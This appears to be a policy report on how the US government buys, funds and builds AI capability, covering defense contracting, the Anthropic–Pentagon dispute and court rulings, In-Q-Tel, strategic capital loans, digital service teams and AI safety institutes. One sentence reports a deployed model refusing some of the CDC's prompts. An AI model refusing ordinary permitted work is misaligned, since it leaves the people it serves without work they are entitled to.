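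The annual defense act for 2026 also loosened the ordinary rules, as Jeremy Burkhart, a lawyer who advises defense companies, explains in Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026). Contracts are now exempt from the cost accounting standards if they are below $35 million, instead of $2.5 million, and full coverage begins at $100 million instead of $50 million. The threshold for certified cost data rose from $2 million to $10 million. A company with a modest Pentagon contract now gets much of this relief without an other transaction. The higher threshold for full coverage should also make more companies "nontraditional", which would make it easier for the Pentagon to give them other transactions.

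### A commercial solutions opening, step by step

The Defense Innovation Unit usually awards its other transactions through a commercial solutions opening. GAO described the process in its February 2025 audit of the unit and followed six projects through it.

The process begins when part of the military brings the unit a problem. For example, the Air Force and other government partners wanted to know whether commercial data could reveal interference with GPS signals. The unit's staff talked to companies and found several that analyze location data and might be able to help. Many of them had never worked for the government. The unit has to find suitable companies because it adapts technology that they already sell or are close to selling, so it is a poor fit for technology that has no commercial market.

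Next the unit publishes a short, broad statement of the problem. Companies have about ten days to reply with a paper of up to five pages or a deck of up to 15 slides. The unit received 132 proposals for a project to build something like an internet in space out of commercial and government networks.

The unit and its military partner then invite the most promising companies to pitch. Companies whose pitches succeed write a full proposal and negotiate an agreement covering the price, the work and the rights to data. The unit aims to finish the evaluation, pitches and negotiation within 60 to 90 days. Several companies may win agreements for the same problem. Four did in the GPS project and nine did in the space project, though the unit could at first afford only eight in the latter.

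A company normally has 12 to 24 months to build and test its prototype. If the prototype works, the military partner may buy it, but has no deadline to decide. The Navy had two successful prototypes of a small underwater vehicle in 2019 and awarded a production contract for one of them in 2023.

In an ordinary purchase, officials often write detailed requirements, then look for the bid that best meets them. In a commercial solutions opening, they can look at the available products before settling on an approach. This is an advantage for a technology that changes as quickly as AI, because requirements written a year earlier might describe an outdated model.

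### Speed, money and the 51 percent

From fiscal year 2016 through 2023, the unit awarded 450 prototype agreements, with about $1.7 billion committed to them. That averages $3.8 million per agreement, far below the cost of training a frontier model.

More than 90 percent of the money came from the unit's partners elsewhere in government. The Air Force, for instance, provided all $52.2 million for two designs of a more fuel-efficient aircraft. This filtered out problems that nobody in the military cared enough about to pay for. It also meant the unit could not have started a large AI project on its own in those years, regardless of its contracting powers.

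The unit missed its 90-day target for about 85 percent of awards, and the average award took about 172 days. In that time, a leading AI company may well release a newer model than the one it pitched. GAO did not compare these awards with ordinary contracts for similar technology, so it is unclear whether the unit was slow by the Pentagon's standards. Officials told the auditors that they were keeping the 90-day target as an ideal.

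The unit's best-known statistic is that 51 percent of its work moves into production. GAO's summary describes this as a share of completed prototypes, but in the full audit it is a share of projects with at least one completed prototype agreement. A project with four competing prototypes therefore counts as a success if the military buys one of them.

Only 62 of the 450 agreements, or 14 percent, had led to production. That figure understates the unit's success, because many of the agreements were still under way and the unit often funds rivals knowing that the military will not buy from all of them. But 51 percent greatly overstates a company's chance of a production contract.

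Even a successful prototype can fail to find a buyer if the office that wanted it cannot get long-term funding. Officials told GAO that a transition rate of about half was a reasonable amount of risk. GAO criticized the unit for not consistently setting a target for transitions, without which nobody could judge whether 62 transitions was a good result. The unit also reported that its production deals were worth up to $5.5 billion in total, which is the most the Pentagon may spend under them, not what it has spent.

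### The default for software

In a March 6, 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to prefer its software acquisition pathway, a set of rules for programs that update their software frequently, for software development, including the software inside weapons. He also made commercial solutions openings and other transactions the default way to buy software under that pathway. In April, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and, in general, other transactions across its purchasing.

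Congress moved in the same direction with the 2026 defense act. The Pentagon's separate legal authority for commercial solutions openings had covered only "innovative" products and services, and the act removed that word. Burkhart expects the opening to become a general tool for buying commercial goods. The winner of a competitive opening can also get a production contract without a new competition, though Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* points out that the Pentagon still has to justify it.

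Offices that now have to use this method may not get the Defense Innovation Unit's results. The unit's military partners and the companies it worked with told GAO that much of the value came from its staff, many of whom had experience in both the armed forces and the technology industry. The partner on the GPS project said it would have struggled to choose the right vendor without them. An office with the same legal powers but without such staff could quickly award an agreement to the wrong company.

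### The agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, not the Defense Innovation Unit, made the agreements with the frontier AI companies. The first was with OpenAI, in June 2025. The Pentagon announced it as a $200 million prototype other transaction, under which OpenAI would develop frontier AI prototypes for combat and administrative work by July 2026. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million at the start, about 1 percent of the total.

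In July the office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling. The agreements were mainly to develop AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision) for various military uses. Anthropic described its agreement as a two-year prototype other transaction, and Google's and xAI's were probably the same kind.

The four ceilings add up to $800 million, though the Pentagon did not commit to spending that much. Judging by the public descriptions, it was funding AI work but hosting none of the training. It appears to have bought engineers' time and the use of the companies' models, but not the weights or a say in what the companies trained next.

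It was also a fairly small customer. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its revenue was running at $10 billion a year, so even the full $200 million in one year would have been about 2 percent of revenue. A customer of that size can get a special version of a product, but it has little influence over the company's main research.

### The dispute over Claude

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The main source for what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

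Anthropic's usage policy for these customers was looser than its commercial one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and the $200 million agreement while both restrictions were in force.

In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Congress did not have AI's capabilities in mind when it wrote existing surveillance law.

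The Pentagon objected that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the undersecretary negotiating for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If that is accurate, a military officer would understandably object. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

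On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since declaring Anthropic a risk implies that it endangers national security, while forcing it to supply Claude implies that national security depends on it.

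Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced a new agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The following week Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

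### What the Pentagon controlled

The court record describes in unusual detail what a government gets when it buys a frontier model. Anthropic delivers a finished model, either to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test it before anyone uses it in operations. After that, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. It also had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which was only a promise in a contract.

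The Pentagon therefore had a great deal of control over the copy it was using, but much less over how that copy behaved, because Anthropic had trained it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, found that the model was refusing some of its prompts. The agency needed Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem, whereas a government that hosted its own model could have retrained it.

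The Pentagon also could not produce Claude's successor, because a deployed model stays as it is and an improved one has to come from the developer. This dependence became awkward within weeks of the ban. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

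The Pentagon had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's agreement suggests he was at least partly right. Competition among AI companies gives a buyer some of the control it lacks over any one of them. The buyer would have much less control if one company had a long lead or all of them insisted on the same restrictions.

### Two courts

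Anthropic had to sue in two places because Hegseth had used two laws. Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27, 2026. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon had initially argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but by the time of the ruling it had largely abandoned the claim that the company had secret access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's public criticism.

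Lin held that Hegseth and the president had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing. The ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic also went beyond anything in the statute. But she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. Anthropic did not dispute this, and said in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the other case, that it had never challenged the Pentagon's right to pick contractors and negotiate terms. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

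The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing the military's AI purchases during a war.

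On September 25 the same three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under the act or the Constitution.

If Lin's account of the technology is right, the Pentagon's original argument that Anthropic might tamper with Claude is weak for a copy the military has already tested and deployed. The argument is stronger for future models, because Anthropic would train each one and no test can reveal everything a model might do. The same is true of OpenAI, Google and every other developer, so a secretary who lost trust in any of them could make a similar case.

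The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. A company negotiating an other transaction now has to consider that it could lose much more than the agreement if it refuses a term. That risk may deter the companies that the exemption was meant to attract.

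Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling bars the wider attempt to make Pentagon contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

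### Buying more control

The Pentagon can bargain over intellectual property in an other transaction, so it could try to negotiate for more than it got from Anthropic, such as a copy of the weights, the right to retrain the model and a guaranteed supply of later versions. An ordinary contract would not provide these by default either, because the FAR requires agencies to buy commercial software under the seller's usual license where that meets their needs.

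A frontier company might refuse to sell its weights, and would charge a great deal if it agreed. The Pentagon would also need its own researchers and computers to retrain the model, or its copy would fall further behind with every new release. It would also have to protect the weights from theft.

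## In-Q-Tel and government investment in private companies

The government can also buy part of a company instead of its product. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment firm, has done this since 1999, and since 2025 the Pentagon has taken much larger stakes in some of its suppliers. Owners usually have some say in how a company is run, so a stake in an AI developer might give the government some of the control that the Pentagon could not get by contract. However, In-Q-Tel's usual investment would buy a negligible share of a frontier AI company at current valuations.

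### A private firm with public money

In-Q-Tel is a tax-exempt nonprofit with nearly 200 employees. Smith (2014), a lawyer who briefed the National Academies on the organization, described its arrangement with the CIA as a five-year charter and an annual contract with a program of work. It now has more than a dozen US government partners and also works for Britain and Australia. Its trustees have included George Tenet, who ran the CIA when the agency created In-Q-Tel.

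In-Q-Tel is a private employer, so its staff are not civil servants and civil service pay ceilings don't apply to them. The tax filings in ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc* list 13 people who earned more than $600,000 in the year to March 2024, well above the most that DARPA can pay. This freedom to pay more would be the most useful part of the arrangement for a government body hosting frontier AI development to copy.

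The procurement rules do not apply for a similar reason. When In-Q-Tel chooses a start-up, one private organization is making a deal with another. In-Q-Tel does not have to advertise or consider every bid, and a start-up it turns down has no federal award to protest. But an agency that later buys the product in quantity is making a government purchase and needs an ordinary contract or an other transaction agreement.

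### From an agency's need to a purchase

*Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025) describes Altaeros, a start-up that made a blimp carrying a communications antenna. Such blimps normally need a crew around the clock, but Altaeros's flew itself. An unnamed agency was spending millions of dollars on a less capable system.

In-Q-Tel looks at about 1,000 companies a year to find ones to invest in. Its associates read trade magazines and newsletters and cold-call promising firms, so it is not limited to those that apply. Technical staff then examine the product closely. One chief executive told a researcher in 2004 that "a bunch of PhDs" had sat in his office for two or three months, asking questions that no commercial customer had asked.

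If the company passes, In-Q-Tel can offer it two kinds of deal, according to In-Q-Tel's *our history*. The main one is a technology development agreement, formerly called a work program, in which In-Q-Tel pays the company $500,000 to $3 million to adapt and license its product for national security users. In the other, In-Q-Tel buys $250,000 to $500,000 of the company's shares, which lets it learn about a new technology and may lead to a development agreement. Both deals give In-Q-Tel a small stake and the right to send an observer to board meetings, who normally hears what the directors hear but has no vote.

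The company then runs a pilot with the agency that needs its technology. At an old mining site outside Boston, officials watched the Altaeros blimp go up and rip apart. The failure could have ended the deal, but the agency suggested that Altaeros buy stronger fabric from one of the military's two suppliers, and the next version worked.

Some pilots lead to sales. Bounce Imaging makes a ball covered in cameras that soldiers or police can throw into a room before entering. The company sold mostly to police when In-Q-Tel invested in 2018. In 2025 its chief executive expected the Pentagon to have nearly 1,000 of its systems by the end of the year, and annual sales to reach $15 million, up from about $1 million. That is a good business but too small for most venture capital firms, and In-Q-Tel argues that companies of this kind need its support.

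### The record

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Contributions received, year to March 2024 | $103.3 million |
| Total assets, March 2024 | $998 million |
| Typical investment | $250,000 to $3 million |
| Companies backed since 1999 | More than 800 |
| Private money invested beside each In-Q-Tel dollar | About $40 |
| Share of products that agencies adopt | No public figure |

Almost all the contributions In-Q-Tel receives are public money. It has also done well as an investor. Its net assets grew from $100 million in March 2011 to $895 million in March 2024. In the year to March 2021 it reported $202 million under "program services", which was probably mostly investment gains, since the same line was negative three years later. Although it keeps its gains, taxpayers still add about $100 million a year, perhaps partly because much of In-Q-Tel's wealth is in shares it cannot easily sell.

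The $40 figure comes from In-Q-Tel itself, and it does not show that In-Q-Tel attracted the money, because venture firms might have backed many of the same companies anyway. Still, Paul Kwan of the venture firm General Catalyst told German that In-Q-Tel's technical vetting was a "stamp of approval", and his firm has invested alongside In-Q-Tel several times.

In-Q-Tel's introductions to government agencies may help companies more than its money does. An executive at Quantum Systems, a German drone maker, credited In-Q-Tel and other US investors with helping the company win work from the CIA and the FBI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US*.

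### Conflicts of interest, secrecy and adoption

Some of In-Q-Tel's trustees have had ties to companies it backed. Fortune (2013) reported that partners of Kleiner Perkins and Greylock, two venture firms that often invest alongside In-Q-Tel, sat on its board. Such a trustee could profit if In-Q-Tel's endorsement raised the value of a company their firm already owned. In-Q-Tel has also run an employee fund that invests in the same companies. A federal official with a similar stake would usually have to sell it or stay out of the decision.

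Defenders of such ties usually say that people who know start-ups well nearly always have them, and that investors choose more carefully when their own money is at risk. This is a good argument for an ordinary venture fund, but a weaker one for In-Q-Tel, whose chief executive, Steve Bowsher, says making money is not its primary goal. An In-Q-Tel employee who owns shares in a start-up gains if it succeeds commercially, even if the CIA never uses its product.

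In-Q-Tel does not disclose how much it has invested, but German estimates the total is at least $1.8 billion. In-Q-Tel replies that it announces most of its investments and that investors commonly keep some private, though private investors are not spending public money. A better defense of the secrecy is that naming a company could reveal what an intelligence agency is working on. The companies are under restrictions too. The maker of a microphone that fits over a back tooth told German that he could not name his customers.

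Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether In-Q-Tel works. Bowsher says it aims for "pilots and adoptions", meaning tests inside the government followed by permanent use. In-Q-Tel doesn't publish an adoption rate, so outsiders have to judge it by successes such as Keyhole, a mapping company it backed in 2003. According to In-Q-Tel, Keyhole's software was helping troops in Iraq within weeks. The software later became Google Earth. By contrast, GAO was able to count how many of the Defense Innovation Unit's prototype agreements had led to production.

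The Pentagon has tried to improve adoption of new technology through its own agreement with the CIA and In-Q-Tel, described in *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026). In-Q-Tel will look for and vet companies in six fields, including applied AI, and the Pentagon will find an office to sponsor each technology that passes. The aim is to get prototypes into battlefield evaluations within 12 months.

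### The Office of Strategic Capital

A start-up with a working prototype may need far more than In-Q-Tel's $3 million to build a factory. The Pentagon created the Office of Strategic Capital in December 2022 to help companies at this stage, mainly by lending to them. Its first loan product offers $10 million to $150 million for facilities and equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital* (2026). More than 200 companies applied, asking for $8.9 billion, when the office had $984 million to lend. The office also lends to investment funds, which add private money and choose the companies themselves.

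On October 8, 2026, the office announced a conditional commitment to lend $150 million to PsiQuantum, which is trying to build a quantum computer that uses light. The loan would pay for test equipment and cooling systems at PsiQuantum's prototype center in Milpitas, California, and the company would add its own money (Dina, 2026, *PsiQuantum loan*). PsiQuantum still has to meet financial, legal and technical conditions, so it may never get the loan.

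PsiQuantum had already signed a $125 million agreement with DARPA in July and a $100 million award from the Commerce Department in September. If the loan closes, three agencies will have committed up to $375 million to the company in about a year. PsiQuantum will still employ the researchers and own the machines.

The office wants to lend much more. When an agency makes a loan, Congress has to set aside only the loan's expected long-run cost, called the credit subsidy, which comes mostly from defaults and below-market interest rates. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) list $1.45 billion for this subsidy in fiscal year 2026 and request $20.2 billion for 2027, 14 times as much. The Pentagon expects to lose about 10 percent of what it lends, so $20 billion would support about $200 billion in loans.

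Congress authorized $200 billion in loans in 2025 but provided only $1.5 billion in subsidy, enough for about $15 billion in loans at the new rate. The request would therefore let the office use lending authority it already has. The money might support less lending than the Pentagon hopes because, according to the budget's forecast, many borrowers will be young companies with subsidy rates above 10 percent. At 20 percent, the requested money would support only $100 billion in loans.

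All but $216 million of the request depends on a separate budget bill. Under the Pentagon's plan for ordinary funding, the subsidy stays below $540 million a year through 2031. The office also has little experience lending at this scale. By May 2026 it had provided $1.25 billion, including conditional offers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Investment Office Would Expand Reach With Funding Boost* (2026). The day before the PsiQuantum announcement, it offered the chipmaker Wolfspeed up to $1.5 billion, more than that total.

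Loans are a poor fit for AI research. A lender wants equipment it can seize or steady revenue to repay the debt, and a failed training run provides neither. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon requests more than $20B for strategic capital loan program in 2027* (2026) lists 31 eligible technologies, including chips, edge computing and quantum computing but not AI models. Congress has since lengthened the list. A lender can forbid a borrower to sell a factory but seldom has any say over the borrower's research.

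### Shares without clear permission

Congress has not let the Office of Strategic Capital buy shares. The House included that power in its version of the 2026 defense act, but the provision did not become law. A person familiar with the process, cited in *Congress rejected Pentagon office’s equity power* (Mueller, 2026), read this as a message that the office lacks the authority.

The Pentagon has bought shares in other ways. In 2025 it announced a $400 million, 15 percent stake in the rare earth miner MP Materials, and later a 10 percent stake in Trilogy Metals. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) argues that the Pentagon never stated a legal basis for these investments and that its likely justifications fail. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $1 billion for a new fund that would invest in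 fields including AI hardware.

Supporters of such stakes expect them to strengthen suppliers, attract private money and earn a return for taxpayers. Critics fear that officials will favor companies the government partly owns, or push those companies to make decisions for political reasons. In June 2026 a Senate committee proposed limiting the Pentagon's direct investments and creating a board to oversee them (Williams 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). Stakes also pass to the next administration, and progressives are already considering how they might use them after the 2028 election (Mueller 2026, *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*).

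### What a stake in a frontier AI company would buy

In October 2025, a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $500 billion. At that price, public money would buy the following shares.

| Investment | Amount | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| In-Q-Tel's largest typical deal | $3 million | 0.0006% |
| One year of contributions to In-Q-Tel | $103 million | 0.02% |
| All of In-Q-Tel's assets | $998 million | 0.2% |
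| The Pentagon's proposed investment fund | $1 billion | 0.2% |
| A stake as large as the one in MP Materials | $75 billion | 15% |

If the company were worth twice as much, each of the first four shares would be half as large, and the 15 percent stake would cost $150 billion. Even the lower price of $75 billion is more than 20 times DARPA's budget for fiscal year 2021.

The same $3 million would buy 10 percent of a start-up valued at $30 million. A company that size has good reason to welcome In-Q-Tel's observer and listen to its advice, especially if In-Q-Tel can introduce it to the CIA. OpenAI would have little reason to let the owner of 0.0006 percent of the company send an observer to its board meetings, and it can reach senior officials without help.

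In-Q-Tel could get a larger share of a company by investing early, as it did in Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. But its share shrinks whenever the company issues new stock to other investors, unless In-Q-Tel buys more. Palantir was worth about $250 billion in 2025, and the government's influence over it now comes mainly from being a large customer. Early investments in AI companies would probably be most useful as a source of information. One CIA official told Bowsher that In-Q-Tel's value to him was "no surprises", because it had usually briefed him on a new technology months before anyone else raised it.

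A much larger stake does not necessarily bring control either. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, but it got no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier it had gained more influence over US Steel without paying anything. It had the power to block the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, and it made its approval conditional on receiving a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as moving production abroad.

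The government could try to negotiate special rights over an AI company, such as a veto on a foreign takeover or on the release of a dangerous model. These would give it more influence than a small block of ordinary shares. But a veto can only block a decision, so the company would still choose what to train next.

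## Government teams that build or test software themselves

When governments use contracts, loans or shares, the engineers work for somebody else. The American and British governments have also hired their own engineers to repair public websites and, more recently, to test frontier AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit researchers from the leading AI companies. However, the institute tests models that those companies have already trained, which takes far fewer people and much less computing power than training them. The American teams have been less secure. In the first six weeks of the second Trump administration, one lost more than a quarter of its staff and another closed.

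### The US Digital Service before 2025

The rescue of HealthCare.gov became the model for the US Digital Service (USDS). Only six people enrolled on the site's first day in October 2013. Engineers and product managers from private companies then joined the government staff and contractors who ran the site and helped them find and fix its faults. USDS's *Stabilizing and Improving HealthCare.gov* reports more than 8 million sign-ups by March 2014. That total seems to include about 2.6 million people who used separate state-run sites. It also doesn't show how many people would have enrolled if the original contractors had fixed the site alone.

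The Digital Service made this emergency method routine by sending small teams into agencies with failing systems. It was part of the White House budget office, which gave agency managers good reason to cooperate. MobiHealthNews' *In-Depth*, an article on the team at the Department of Health and Human Services, quotes a promise to give recruits "air cover and license to work on complicated problems".

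Recruits could stay for as little as three months, and MobiHealthNews put the average tour at one year. USDS says it hired more than 700 people in its first decade and spent less than half as much on recruiting as private companies do.

Hack the Pentagon, which the service's team at the Pentagon ran in spring 2016, has unusually clear numbers. It paid outsiders to find security flaws in public military websites. More than 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 genuine flaws. The program cost about $150,000. Ash Carter, then the defense secretary, estimated that hiring a firm for an ordinary security audit would have cost more than $1 million, though nobody ran one for comparison. The outsiders did the testing, and the government team's achievement was to persuade the Pentagon to allow it.

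The service could not meet the demand for its help. Agencies made more than 100 requests in fiscal year 2023, and it took on 49 engagements. In its 2024 report, USDS described the same problem even though the team was larger than ever.

Agencies also had to maintain the repaired systems once the team left. Contractors delivered most of the government's digital services, as USDS acknowledged in 2016, so an agency without good engineers of its own went back to relying on them. USDS tried to fix this by helping agencies set up permanent digital teams, and worked with 11 agencies on the fiscal year 2025 budget.

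### The US DOGE Service

After President Trump renamed the organization the US DOGE Service in January 2025, its new leaders interviewed the existing staff about their work. On February 14, they dismissed about 40 people by email. Another 21 resigned together on February 25, in a letter saying that they would not use their skills to compromise core government systems or dismantle public services. The two groups made up more than a quarter of the roughly 220 people who had worked there in 2024.

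On March 1 the General Services Administration closed 18F, its own software group, and told the staff that their work was "non-critical". 18F had about 90 employees, who built and improved software for other agencies for a fee. Those agencies had to find somebody else to finish the work.

The administration argued that the government was too big and wasted money, and that a team with access to agencies' computer systems could find the waste. DOGE claims to have saved $215 billion, partly by canceling grants, leases and duplicate software licenses. Its public receipts do not fully document that total, according to Fox Business' *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told a House hearing that DOGE had made "some really important strides", but he planned no closing report on its work, E&E News reported. Savings from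 canceled grants and leases are not evidence that the new service repairs software better than the old one did.

Federal workers, states and activists sued to stop the cuts, arguing that allies of Elon Musk, who initially led the effort, operated with little transparency. Some of the critics' questions may never be answered, because federal ethics officials told GAO they had no plans to review the service's ethics program in the next four years, since the temporary DOGE unit inside it had closed. But people from that unit were still working across the government after it closed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026).

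The DOGE Service still exists. People Matters reports that it has moved from cutting costs to improving services for citizens, which is closer to its original job. According to USDS's *How we work*, the renamed office still offers tours of up to four years. In April 2026 the White House asked Congress for $35 million to fund it. A president could restore the original name and mission with another order, but replacing the engineers who left would take much longer.

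### US Tech Force

Ten months after the dismissals, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) began recruiting technologists again. Its US Tech Force offers two-year posts on agencies' modernization projects, mainly to people early in their careers. The Biden administration had used the same recruiting methods (Newhouse, 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*).

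OPM reviews Tech Force applications centrally and offers the successful candidates to agencies, so agencies do not need to run their own searches. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) lists the State, Treasury, Defense and Labor departments among the many participants. Agencies appoint the recruits under Schedule A, as the Digital Service did, which should shorten the process, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

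Hiring was slow anyway. OPM wanted 1,000 people in the first group. By May 2026 it had hired about 200, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500, half the planned number, by mid-November, when OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that the program was "going really well." FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports these figures.

Tech Force had enough candidates, and much of the delay in hiring came after OPM had found them. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies on June 2 that they could choose from 1,829 qualified technology candidates, including some from other programs. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that it took a long time to bring a new recruit on board. Kupor said that agencies' personnel officials were confused about how the usual hiring rules applied,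 according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security program for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans preference had made hiring difficult, and his agency temporarily put him on leave because of the post.

A government body that ran frontier AI development would face many of the same delays, and the researchers it wanted to hire would have better-paid offers while they waited.

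### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has had more success recruiting these researchers. Its government set up a task force on frontier AI in 2023, made it the AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it claims a "unique structure" that lets it operate like a start-up. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chairs it. The institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

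The institute pays its researchers more than other civil servants at the same grade earn. In its 2025 job advertisements, the most senior researchers could earn £145,000 a year, including about £69,000 in ordinary civil service salary and a "technical talent allowance" of about £76,000. This was roughly $190,000, which is slightly less than the top of the US General Schedule and about an eighth of OpenAI's average stock award. AI salaries are lower in London than in San Francisco, so a British researcher gives up less by joining, but many of the institute's staff could still earn much more elsewhere.

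The AI Security Institute attracts researchers partly by offering access that no company can. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement describes a project that compares "reasoning traces" from several AI companies. These traces are the text a model produces while it works through a problem, and companies usually keep the full version private. A researcher at OpenAI can study OpenAI's traces but not Anthropic's, whereas a researcher at the institute may be able to study both. The advertisement also promises colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, so the institute's early success in hiring well-known people probably makes later hiring easier.

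AI companies also let the institute test models before release, so it has a chance to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards while the company can still fix them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits the institute with routinely finding vulnerabilities that other government agencies miss.

### The American counterpart

The United States also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term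 more aspirational than accurate.

The center tests models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and compares American models with foreign ones. It depends on voluntary agreements with AI companies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that cover testing before release (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

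| | UK AI Security Institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million (roughly $85 million) | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a temporary loan in fiscal year 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's total staff |
| Access to unreleased models | Yes, by arrangement with companies | Yes, under voluntary agreements |
| Leadership, November 2026 | Permanent chair | Acting director, who also runs NIST |

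Published comparisons of the two budgets differ, probably because only some include the loan. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) put the center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, counting only the $10 million. Transformer's estimate that the British institute has almost six times as much money fits a total of $15 million for the center, with the loan included.

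The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it, or $26 million for a minimal version. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop (2026)). NIST planned to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027.

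The center also had leadership problems in 2026 that more money would not have prevented. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, then gave the job to Chris Fall while Burns was still being hired. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell 2026) quotes no specific reason from the department, but Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary.

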